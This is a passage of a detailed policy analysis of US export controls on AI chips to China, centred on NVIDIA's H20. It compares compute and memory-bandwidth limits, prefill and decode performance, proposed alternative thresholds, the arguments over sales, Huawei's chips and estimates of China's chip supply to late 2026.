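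Weak chips can also lack the memory for their share of the work. *Cronus* (2025) describes pairs in which the low-end chip handles decode but has little room for the KV cache, so the stronger chip, which handles prefill, periodically has to wait. This would be a problem for V100s with 32 GB, but much less so for H20s.

Combining chips from different makers requires extra engineering. Operators of mixed NVIDIA and Huawei fleets would face these problems:

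- **Copying.** Data may have to pass through the host computer's memory on its way to the network, according to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026).
- **Number formats.** The chips often support different low-precision formats, so one side has to convert the cache. This can happen within NVIDIA's range too, since an A100 cannot compute with an FP8 cache from an H20.
- **Layout.** Chips arrange the cache differently in memory. Park (2026), in *HAWK*, avoids a separate rearranging step by writing each piece directly to the place where the receiving chip needs it.

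Good communication software does not make up for a slow chip. *HetCCL* (2026) found that an A800 paired with another maker's chip had 33% lower throughput than two A800s on a small Qwen model. The chips' processing speed limited throughput, not the link between them.

### How many strong chips an H20 fleet needs

The number of strong nodes needed to read prompts for one H20 decode node is:

strong nodes per H20 node = (prompt length / answer length) × (H20 decode rate / strong node's prefill rate)

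For DeepSeek-R1 with 4,096-token prompts and 1,536-token answers, one H100 could process prompts for about 3.3 H20s generating answers. This estimate uses a prefill (prompt-processing) rate of 50,300 tokens per second for the H100 and Ant Group's decode (answer-generation) rate of 5,700 for the H20, both per eight-chip server. One H800 could process prompts for about 2.1 H20s at the 4,026 tokens per second per chip that Zuo and colleagues report for DeepSeek's H800s in production.

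The ratio varies widely with the workload. At the same H100 rate, a reasoning workload with prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 4,000 needs only one H100 for every 35 H20s. In Moonshot's test, where prompts were 26 times as long as answers, sending every prompt to the H200s would take 1.3 H200s for each H20.

On the 4,096-token workload, a hundred H20 nodes alone would use 48 nodes for prefill and finish about 193 requests per second. Adding 30 H100 nodes for prefill would free all the H20s for decode and raise the total to about 370. But the H100s would add almost as much if they handled whole requests themselves, because they run both phases of DeepSeek's model about three times as fast as H20s. If the H100s were no faster than H20s at decode, the two fleets working separately would finish only about 280 requests per second. Dividing the work therefore adds throughput mainly for models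 that H20s decode well, such as those with grouped-query attention.

For DeepSeek's models, the benefit is a shorter wait. At these rates, an H20 node takes 1.9 seconds to read a 32,000-token prompt, compared with 0.64 seconds for an H100 node.

The strong chips could also be abroad if the model's cache is small enough. A foreign data centre can supply about 760 H200s to Chinese companies before it reaches the threshold in the November 2026 rule. If H200s read prompts as fast as H100s, 760 of them could read prompts for about 2,500 H20s on the 4,096-token workload.

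## Testing whether a limit on compute also limits inference

The H20 meets the 2023 limits and still decodes well, but it is only one design, built on a die NVIDIA already had. A more general test of the rule is to hold a chip's TPP at the legal limit, let the designer choose everything else, and measure how much inference performance remains.

A data-centre chip with a single die is in practice limited to a TPP just under 2,400, about 15% of the H100's. It can therefore process prompts (prefill) at no more than about 15% of the H100's peak rate, whatever memory it has. Decode for a few users depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which isn't a criterion in either tier of 3A090, so the designer can add as much as the chip has room for.

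*RPU* (2026) explains that memory bandwidth grows with a die's perimeter rather than its area, because every HBM stack needs a dense row of connections along the edge. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the H100's memory delivers 68 GB/s per millimetre of edge. A square die of the H100's size has about 114 mm of edge, so it could reach at most 7.8 TB/s with this memory, and somewhat less because links to other chips also need space on the edge. The smaller H20 has about half that bandwidth. The limit on performance density favours large dies, whose longer edges allow more bandwidth.

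### A search through compliant designs

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) identified which chip features the rules limit, then searched compliant designs for those that run language models fastest. The optimised designs were 4% better at prefill and 27% better at decode than "a restricted device baseline".

The roofline model predicts this unevenness, since the rules limit compute, which prefill needs, but not memory bandwidth, which decode needs. Both percentages are relative to the baseline, so they don't show how close a compliant design can come to an H100 or a B200. They also describe designs that no one has manufactured.

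Ning and Wentzlaff also examined how well TPP predicts a chip's speed on real workloads. They found that designs with the same theoretical compute can perform very differently, and that adding architectural limits to the existing measures narrowed the spread of results by a factor of up to 42.4. Among real chips, the V100 and the H20 have similar TPPs but very different memory bandwidths, so TPP alone is a poor predictor of decode speed.

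Searches of this kind may soon become much cheaper. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems found architectures two to three times better than human-designed baselines, using general-purpose AI models with no special training in chip design. The systems did not search for chips that comply with export rules, but a company could give the same tools a TPP limit.

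### Two simulations of chips with less arithmetic

*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) shows why cutting a chip's compute does little to slow decode. It introduces LLMCompass, a simulator that estimates how long a chip with given specifications would take to run a model. The simulator's estimates differed from measurements on real hardware by an average of 0.7% for prefill and 7.5% for decode.

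The simulation ran a layer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on four chips at 16 bits, with eight requests of 2,048 tokens each. One design had a quarter of the arithmetic capacity of the A100's full die but the same 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, on a die 42% smaller. Its prefill took 3.25 times as long, while its decode was only 0.1% slower, a difference far smaller than the simulator's error.

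This design has 128 cores, each with four 8-by-8 grids of arithmetic units. Each unit performs two operations per cycle at 1.41 GHz, which gives 92 TFLOP/s and a TPP of about 1,480. That is below 1,600, so the design falls outside both tiers at any density. The A100's full die, with all its cores working, would have a TPP of about 5,900 and belong to the upper tier. The design therefore matches a controlled chip's decoding speed on this workload without being subject to the controls.

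Varying the bandwidth had the opposite effect, changing decode speed much more than prefill. Raising it from 0.8 to 2 TB/s made decode 1.88 times as fast but cut prefill time by only 14%. Raising it from 2 to 3.2 TB/s improved decode speed by another 26% and prefill by 3.5%.

The density rule favors leaving disabled silicon on a chip, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Another LLMCompass design shows how. It has half the full die's cores and the same memory, and it kept 95% of the performance on whole requests, ranging from 80% with long prompts and short answers to 99% with short prompts and long answers. Its TPP is about 2,960. On its own 478 mm² die, the density is 6.2, which puts it in the upper tier. If a manufacturer instead disabled half the cores on the original 826 mm² die, the chip would run at the same speed, but its density would be 3.6, which would put it in the lower tier.

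The SPAD study applies LLMCompass to the H100 and describes two chip designs, one for prefill and one for decode. The decode chip has 55% of the H100's arithmetic speed, the same memory and smaller caches. Its estimated die area is 36% smaller and its rated power 28% lower, yet it keeps 97% of a modelled H100's decode performance on average and 69% of its prefill performance. The test model was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. With 256 or more requests, the decode chip can fall further behind because arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

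Decode speed also depends on how a designer cuts the arithmetic. Halving the number of cores on the modelled H100 made decode 22% slower with 64 requests. The SPAD chip has nearly as large a cut in arithmetic, but it slows decode far less because it has more cores than the H100, each with smaller arithmetic units. Larger units are harder to fill in decode because each request supplies few rows.

Selling SPAD's decode chip to China would require a licence. Its TPP is about 8,640 because its designers were minimising cost and stopped reducing compute when prefill became too slow. Reducing the TPP to 2,400 would leave 150 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and a break-even batch size of about 45. With 64 requests, arithmetic on the weights would then take at least 1.4 times as long as reading them. A compute limit therefore slows decode once batches are large enough.

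Both simulations also used models that suit chips with little computing power. GPT-3 and BLOOM are dense, and every attention head has its own keys and values, so attention needs few operations per byte. But Meng and Pan measured the H20 running DeepSeek's attention design at less than a fifth of the H800's speed. For such a model, the compute limit slows even decode. Model developers can adapt too, as StepFun did by choosing an attention design that needs fewer operations per byte.

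### Bandwidth per unit of TPP

Dividing a chip's memory bandwidth by its TPP shows how much potential decode performance it offers per unit of TPP, the measure the rules count. This ratio is the inverse of the ridge point, up to a constant factor. The table also shows how many of each chip add up to 12,000,000 TPP, the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, and their total bandwidth and memory.

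| Chip | GB/s per unit of TPP | Chips in 12,000,000 TPP | Total bandwidth (PB/s) | Total memory (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H800 | 0.21 | 760 | 2.5 | 61 |
| B200 | 0.21 | 330 | 2.6 | 60 |
| H200 | 0.30 | 760 | 3.6 | 107 |
| SPAD decode chip | 0.39 | 1,390 | 4.7 | 111 |
| A100 80 GB, A800 | 0.41 | 2,400 | 4.9 | 192 |
| V100 | 0.45 | 6,000 | 5.4 | 192 |
| LLMCompass design, quarter compute | 1.35 | 8,120 | 16 | 650 |
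| H20 96 GB | 1.69 | 5,070 | 20 | 486 |
| H20 141 GB | 2.03 | 5,070 | 24 | 715 |

For the same total TPP, 96 GB H20s provide eight times as much bandwidth as H100s. This comparison is only an illustration, because H20s do not count towards the actual threshold. *The H20 Problem*, by the American think tank IFP, places H20s in entry 3A991 when they are exported as chips and 4A994 when they are exported in computers, and the rule covers neither entry.

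The eightfold difference also overstates the gain in output. In the closest comparisons on DeepSeek's models, an H100 node did about three times the work of an H20 node. The H20 fleet has 6.7 times as many chips, so it would do about 2.2 times as much work as the H100 fleet in both phases. It would also need about 2 MW at the chips' rated power, compared with 0.5 MW for the H100s. A fixed TPP budget therefore still limits inference, but an operator who chooses H20s can run at least twice as much of it.

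Comparisons based on compute can also exaggerate how much a policy change affects the limit on inference. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that recent changes to the controls could reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios match what you would get by comparing a leading chip with a TPP of about 56,000 first with the H20 and then with the H200. If that chip is the B300, which has 8 TB/s of bandwidth, the bandwidth gap shrinks only from 2 times to 1.7 times. Allowing H200 sales therefore makes a much larger difference to training and prefill than to decode with few users.

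A fixed limit on compute would also fall behind new chips faster than a fixed limit on bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. If those trends continued for five years, compute would grow about 11-fold and bandwidth less than threefold. A chip held to today's TPP limit would fall far behind in prefill but could keep up in bandwidth, because the tiers let its maker adopt new kinds of memory.

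### What other limits would catch

The next table applies three possible limits to several chips. The bandwidth threshold of 2 TB/s is only an example, chosen to be below the H20's bandwidth. The "combined" column requires both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a bandwidth of at least 2 TB/s.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (TB/s) | Present tiers | 2 TB/s limit | Packaged with controlled HBM | Combined |
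|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 96 GB | 2,368 | 4.0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A100 80 GB | 4,992 | 2.04 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| V100 | 2,000 | 0.90 | no | no | yes | no |
| L20 | 1,912 | 0.86 | no | no | no | no |
| LLMCompass design, quarter compute | 1,480 | 2.0 | no | yes | yes | no |
| SPAD prefill chip | 30,700 | 2.05 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,700 | 1.79 | yes | no | no | no |
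| Groq LPU | 5,800 | none | yes | no | no | no |
| Skymizer HTX-301 | 59 | 0.10 | no | no | no | no |

**A bandwidth threshold** is the most direct way to cover the H20, and is one of two additions IFP proposed to the existing measures. A limit of 2 TB/s would also cover the A100 and the cheap LLMCompass design, but not the V100 or the L20.

A bandwidth limit alone would miss chips that make up for low bandwidth with large memory capacity, which Davies and colleagues call the first challenge in serving large models. Another LLMCompass design, with 512 GB of ordinary DRAM and only 1 TB/s of bandwidth, could run batches more than 12 times as large as the A100's full die could, and had 1.42 times the throughput. Its latency was nine times worse, so it would suit background work but not chat. The present tiers already cover this design because its TPP is about 11,800. That is a good reason to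 add a bandwidth limit to the TPP limit instead of replacing the TPP limit.

A bandwidth limit also gives makers a reason to build more, smaller chips, the same tactic that led BIS to add a limit on performance density. Together, two 1.9 TB/s chips have almost the bandwidth of one H20, though splitting a model across more chips adds communication delays.

Among ordinary products, gaming cards are closest to the 2 TB/s memory bandwidth limit. The RTX 5090's memory delivers 1.79 TB/s, and SPAD's prefill chip reaches 2.05 TB/s with the same type of memory, GDDR7, so the next generation of gaming cards could cross the limit. A 3 TB/s limit would leave more room and still cover the H20, but this test would no longer cover the A100.

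IFP's other option is a ban that would extend the December 2024 HBM controls to data-centre AI chips that already contain such memory. BIS could reuse its existing definition of controlled memory without choosing a new threshold for finished chips. The ban would cover the H20 and any similar chip, however low its computing power.

A limit on HBM would not cover chips with other kinds of memory. The L20 uses GDDR6, and *AFD-Ledger* found that its best configuration for separating attention from experts used L20s instead of H20s. SPAD's prefill chip has no HBM, but reaches 80% of a modelled H100's decode performance and 108% of its prefill performance. The TPP limit would still cover that chip, but not a version with lower arithmetic throughput.

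HBM also appears in some server processors, network equipment and reprogrammable chips used in telecoms and laboratories. IFP's wording would exempt most of these products by covering only AI chips "designed or marketed for use in a data center". Whether a chip is covered would then depend partly on its marketing, which a seller can change more easily than its design.

A rule that combines two measures can cover a chip that exceeds either limit, or only a chip that exceeds both. The January 2026 policy for H200s takes the first approach, making a chip ineligible for case-by-case review if either its TPP or its bandwidth is too high.

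Requiring both conditions spares more ordinary products. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the existing compute limits already covered three Tachyum server processors and Tesla's D1 chip, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to qualify for the notification exception. Bill Drexel of the think tank CNAS warned in *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse* that a limit based only on compute would have to reach less powerful chips and could affect gaming. A bandwidth condition could exempt many of these products, but adding it to the present tiers would also exempt chips with fast arithmetic and modest memory, which are useful for prefill.

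If a limit applies only above a minimum TPP, a chipmaker can avoid it by lowering a chip's TPP. NVIDIA could reduce the H20's TPP from 2,368 to just under 1,600 and keep all its bandwidth. The break-even batch size on a dense model would fall from 37 to 25, but decode with fewer than 25 users would be no slower. The combined limit in the table would then not cover the chip, just as it does not cover the LLMCompass design.

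Ning and Wentzlaff's finding supports combined metrics in general more strongly than it supports any particular threshold. If the right measures predict performance within a narrower range, a regulator can cover chips with a given level of AI performance while affecting fewer other chips. Ning and Wentzlaff also show how rules could define gaming chips by architectural features that inherently limit AI performance, instead of by how companies market them.

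**Chips without fast external memory.** None of the three limits above covers a chip that keeps its working data on the die. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) gives the Groq LPU an 8-bit ridge point of about 9, lower than that of any chip discussed so far. Each LPU stores only 230 MB, so holding DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits would take about 1,700 of them. NVIDIA now sells racks based on a later Groq design. Each rack has 32 trays, and each tray holds eight chips with a combined 4 GB of on-chip memory. The same model's 4-bit weights would need at least three of these racks. The original LPU exceeds the TPP limit, but a maker could build smaller versions that stay below it.

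At the other extreme, the Skymizer HTX-301 uses an old 28-nanometre process and ordinary DDR5 memory. Its bandwidth per unit of TPP is about the same as the H20's. A card with eight of these chips holds 512 GB, enough for DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits. Yuan and Long, who argue for this design, estimate that a $28,000 server could serve two users at 20 tokens per second each, at about $12 per million tokens. By the same method, a 96-GPU cluster costs $0.26 per million tokens. A rule on advanced chips would not cover the HTX-301, but an operator that relied on this chip would pay roughly 46 times as much per token.

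A limit on the total quantity of chips in a fleet addresses the possibility, left open by every per-chip threshold, that a buyer combines many weaker chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the export controls assume that restricted buyers cannot gain equivalent capacity this way, but provide no means of preventing it. A quantity limit could cover large orders of H20s, L20s or even smaller chips.

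The effect of a cap depends on its unit, however. If the cap counts TPP, a buyer can get the most bandwidth by choosing H20s, as the yardstick above shows. A bandwidth cap of 2.5 PB/s would treat 760 H100s and about 635 of the smaller H20s as equal, but it would undercount chips that are strongest at prefill. Separate caps on TPP and bandwidth would cover both prefill and decode.

Governments can set such a limit in several ways. The January policy caps exports of each product as a share of its US sales. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes lowering the yearly amount that a single firm may receive under a licence exception for smaller quantities. The supercomputer rule limits each site, to about 2,700 H20s according to IFP. That is fewer than the 4,500 calculated earlier, apparently because IFP counts a faster, reduced-precision 32-bit format. By IFP's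 count, Chinese buyers would have had to divide the 1.3 million H20s they had ordered by early 2025 among some 500 sites to stay within the limit.

A quantity limit would miss chips that buyers already own, smuggled chips, and orders that one buyer divides among several companies. It would hardly affect people who buy a single gaming card. The ordinary users it would be most likely to restrict are large cloud companies, weather services and research centres, which buy thousands of chips for work unrelated to frontier AI. To apply the limit fairly, BIS would need to know who ultimately uses each shipment, which it does not need to know when it classifies a chip from its datasheet.

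## Judging what the remaining inference capacity makes possible

How much the remaining inference capacity matters depends on what the controls are for. Chip controls could aim to slow a rival's training of new models, limit how widely the rival deploys its existing models, or deny computing power to an AI system acting outside human control. American policy targets both training and deployment. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit the computing power Chinese companies have to "develop and deploy" frontier models. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

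The limit on arithmetic restricts training roughly as intended. At peak speed, H20s would need nearly seven times as long for a training run as the same number of H100s. An A100 is better for training than an H20 because its 16-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, while a V100 is slightly worse than an H20 and lacks BF16. The limit restricts deployment much less. An H20 does about a third as much work as an H100 on DeepSeek's models, and it can beat the H100 at decode on models with grouped-query attention.

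Much of the dispute over the H20 is about whether training and deployment are still separate activities. If they were, the H20 would be a problem only for someone who wanted to limit deployment.

### The case for controlling inference chips

IFP argued in early 2025 that inference had become part of developing frontier models. Developers use it to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, and finished models give better answers when they can use more computation for reasoning. In *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala adds that AI agents run continuously and that, with more inference capacity, automated researchers could try more ideas in parallel. He describes a loop in which reasoning models write better training data, which produces better base models and then better reasoning models.

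Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar case to the Commerce Secretary in April. She noted that BIS had already restricted the high-bandwidth memory inside the H20 but not the H20 itself. She also cited an earlier letter she had written with Republican Senator Josh Hawley, so the position had support in both parties.

The argument applies only partly to reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is mostly decode, but adjusting the weights is ordinary training, which takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, which has 37 billion active parameters, that is about 222 billion operations per token.

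Somala says chips typically use 30% to 50% of their arithmetic capacity in training. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the two chips compare as follows:

| Tokens per second per chip | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attempts (measured in services) | 710 | 1,850 |
| Training on them (calculated) | 270 | 1,780 |
| Share of chip time spent on training | 73% | 51% |

A company with only H20s would spend nearly three quarters of its chip time on training updates, which H20s do badly. If it also had some H800s, each H800 could train on the output of 2.5 H20s. H20s are therefore most useful for model development when they free better chips from inference. Developers who discard most attempts before training would need even fewer strong chips, and 8-bit training would speed up the updates on both chips.

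Synthetic data suits the H20 better still, because generating it requires no weight updates. However, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that Chinese developers increasingly train their models on the answers of more capable ones, a practice called distillation. When those answers come from an American model, the inference runs on the American company's chips rather than the Chinese developer's own. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, Chinese developers will have to generate more data on their own chips, which would make the H20 more valuable.

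Other parts of the case are weaker. IFP and Somala both rely on the claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which is at best an upper limit for decode. Somala also says that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the inference performance of a current one. That is about right for a single user, since the A100 reached 76% of the H100's speed on DeepSeek-R1. It is too high for total output, since the A100 produced half as much as an H100 on the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 3% to 6% as much on DeepSeek-R1 with the software tested.

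Somala's boldest argument is that efficient models could more than make up for China's lack of hardware. If controls left China with a fifteenth of America's hardware but Chinese models ran 30 times more efficiently, China could run twice as much inference as America. The figure of 30 is based on an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 costs 27 times less to run than o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. OpenAI doesn't publish its costs, so the estimate probably compares prices, which include profit. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and many of its methods, so American companies can use them too, and an efficiency gain available to both countries doesn't change the ratio between their inference capacities.

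His point about scattered chips is stronger. Many Chinese firms bought chips during a rush to build models in 2023, then gave up, leaving small clusters poorly suited to training frontier models. Inference doesn't need large clusters. Ant Group's full copy of R1 uses 32 chips, and one server of the larger H20s can run DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A limit on cluster size, like the supercomputer rule, therefore restricts training far more than deployment.

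Somala also argues for acting early. He estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because buyers keep using the chips they already have. Chips stay useful for inference longer than for training, so a control on inference chips would take longer to have its full effect.

### H20s used for training

H20s have also been used to train at least one large model, Hunyuan-Large, according to its developer, the Chinese company Tencent. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the model's published code in *Whack-a-Chip*.

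The code is consistent with Tencent's statement that it used the H20. It calls NVIDIA's communication library, which rules out AMD's chips, and uses BF16, which rules out the V100 and earlier chips. It also uses a form of direct communication between servers that NVIDIA reserves for data-centre products. But the A100 and H100 meet all of these requirements too, so only Tencent's statement identifies the chip as the H20.

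The size of the training run is plausible. Tencent reports that the model has 52 billion active parameters and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens, which implies 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. IFP says the supercomputer rule allows about 2,700 H20s at one site. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need about five months.

IFP's own calculation gives at least four months, and IFP infers that Tencent probably used a larger cluster and so broke the rule. Five months is slow for a company competing on model releases, but it is possible, so the calculation makes a larger cluster likely but doesn't prove that Tencent used one.

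The same 2,700 H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 400 H100s. Hunyuan-Large therefore shows that H20s can train a strong 2024 model, though this takes nearly seven times as many chips as it would with H100s. That may be worthwhile for a developer with plenty of H20s and no better chips.

### Arguments for selling

NVIDIA says withdrawing from China would hurt the United States. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued in July 2025 that selling China chips well behind the best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The government also earns tariff revenue from H200 sales.

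The argument about dependence has some basis, because the fastest H20 services run on kernels written for NVIDIA's chips, and moving to another maker means rewriting much of that code. But selling chips holds back a Chinese competitor only if that competitor loses sales as a result. IFP expects demand in China to far exceed what Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, can produce. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, each H20 adds to China's capacity without taking a sale from Huawei. The case for selling gets stronger as Huawei's production grows.

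Opponents of the sales, including IFP and Warren, also argued that NVIDIA could not meet demand, so making H20s for China used factory capacity that could have produced better chips for American companies. The supply condition in the January 2026 rule addresses this concern. Even so, NVIDIA made H200s for China that no one is using, according to the figures for late 2026.

Gupta and colleagues criticise the controls for a different reason. They argue that any threshold based on a chip's performance will fail, because better software keeps making weak chips more useful. Their examples include mixture-of-experts models, 16-bit training, quantisation, and programs that divide a model among many chips. They also object that a threshold doesn't account for what people will do with the models they train on the chips.

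A fixed hardware threshold allows more capable models every year. V4-Pro produces slightly more tokens per H20 than R1 did a year earlier, despite having 2.4 times as many parameters. But most of the techniques behind this gain also work on an H100, so they do not remove its lead. Whether the controls are futile depends on their goal. Better software will eventually defeat a threshold meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability, but the threshold can still help the United States stay ahead.

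Gupta and colleagues also understate how much the rules removed from the H20. They put its performance at three quarters of the H100's, but according to the datasheets, it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth.

### Huawei's chips and Beijing's limits

Controls on American chips achieve less if buyers can get equally good ones elsewhere. In early 2025, IFP found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was not competitive. It put the 910C at about 60% of the H100's inference performance, a figure that Somala traces to DeepSeek.

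Later measurements showed much better performance. In the CloudMatrix384 study, Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on a system that joins 384 of these chips with fast links. The table compares their results with those of two services described earlier, all at about 50 milliseconds per output token.

| Tokens per second per chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (Ant Group) | 2,060 | 675 |
| H800 (DeepSeek) | 4,030 | 1,850 |
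| Ascend 910C (Huawei) | 6,690 | 1,940 |

With a stricter limit of 15 milliseconds, the 910C still produced 538 tokens per second. Huawei helped run the study, and benchmarks usually give higher rates than real traffic, the source of DeepSeek's figures. Even so, the 910C is clearly faster than the H20 on this model. The gap would be smaller for a model with grouped-query attention, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth.

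Huawei's problem is the number of chips it can make. IFP says Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC, violating export rules, and stockpiled over a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it. Each 910C contains two dies, so the dies are enough for about a million chips. On DeepSeek's models, a million 910Cs would do the work of about three million H20s, more than the 2.3 million that IFP counted as delivered or on order.

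That output would take years at the pace Huawei planned for 2025, which Somala gives as 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B. After the stockpile runs out, production depends on how many dies and how much memory Chinese factories can make. Huawei's chips therefore weaken the claim that China has no good alternative to the H20, but China may not have enough of them.

China's government is also limiting purchases of American chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that officials want companies to rely less on American technology. It cites an earlier report by The Information that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

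Beijing is thus reserving the best American chips it lets into China for training, the use that American controls are mainly meant to prevent. It is also trying to replace American chips in inference, where the H20 is strongest. If that policy succeeds, a ban on inference chips will matter less each year, and each H200 sold will go to training.

### What was available by late 2026

IFP estimated that China had about a million H20s in early 2025. This fits SemiAnalysis's estimate, which Somala cites, that NVIDIA made over a million in 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million, worth about $16 billion, before the April 2025 licence requirement cut deliveries short.

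NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, or about 370,000 chips at the price the orders imply. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, after licences had resumed, it sold only about $50 million worth. China's stock of H20s is therefore probably between 1 million and 1.4 million, depending on how many of the early 2025 deliveries the Institute for Progress had already counted.

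H200s arrived slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

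By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, one person told Reuters. Two people said that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. Those 600,000 would have the memory bandwidth of 720,000 H20s and the arithmetic speed of 4 million.

NVIDIA's accounts are hard to reconcile with that stockpile. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If that paid for 600,000 chips, each cost $4,000. An H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in mainland China in late 2025, or roughly $38,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 63,000 chips, which fits the deliveries of 10,000 per company. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the stockpile estimate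 is too high.

The company has since stopped these shipments without explaining why, and had no plans to resume them as of 17 November.

Chinese companies have also turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful graphics card that the rules permit. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) counts more than 3 million cards on order. NVIDIA might fill only 5% to 10% of those orders, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put total orders at 6 million by early November and forecast that only tens of thousands of cards would arrive by early 2027. NVIDIA's production capacity, rather than the export rules, limits the supply of these cards.

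Smuggling is the least certain part of the supply. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Prices suggest supply remained tight in 2026. A person familiar with the market told Reuters that an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier, and that a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan.

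| Chips | Quantity | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H20s in China, early 2025 | about 1 million | IFP |
| H20s on order, early 2025 | 1.3 million, mostly undelivered | IFP |
| H200s delivered to the mainland by November 2026 | about 10,000 each for several companies | one person, in AsiaOne |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | two people, in AsiaOne |
| RTX PRO 5500s due by early 2027 | tens of thousands | Radar Digital |
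| Advanced chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | CNAS |
| Ascend 910Cs possible from stockpiled parts | about 1 million | IFP |

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which there is no comparable estimate. The best evidence that rented chips matter is what companies expect if they lose them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company said it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

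Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November. It had already fallen behind, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One person said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three to four times as large.

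These are forecasts by unnamed people, made within a week of the rule taking effect. Existing services also have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for a B300 fell by 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19. Demand for AI chips was weakening elsewhere too, so the rule may not have caused the fall.

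The expected delays are all to new models. No one has reported that a Chinese company expects to run short of chips for serving its existing models, though losing rented chips could force companies to use more of their domestic stock for training.

### How many model instances a thousand chips can run

Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips and wants to run as many simultaneous DeepSeek-R1 sessions as possible, each producing at least 12 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Each request has a prompt of 4,096 tokens and an answer of 1,536 tokens.

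Some of the chips have to process prompts while the others generate answers. If R is the prefill rate and D the decode rate of one chip, a request takes 4,096/R seconds of one chip's time in prefill and 1,536/D seconds in decode. The share of chips available for decode is:

decode share = (1,536 / D) / (4,096 / R + 1,536 / D)

At Ant Group's basic service level, an H20 can process 2,060 prompt tokens or generate 714 answer tokens per second. At these rates, a request takes 1.99 seconds of chip time to process the prompt (prefill) and 2.15 seconds to generate the answer (decode), so 52% of the chips can be used for decode. Out of 1,000 chips, those 520 handle 48 requests each, for a total of about 25,000 sessions. Ignoring prefill would have given 48,000.

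The table also shows two estimates for the A100. One uses the speeds that Hartford and v2ray measured on single nodes. The other assumes better software, with Meituan's decode rate and an H20 node's prefill rate, which is about half of the A100's 16-bit ceiling.

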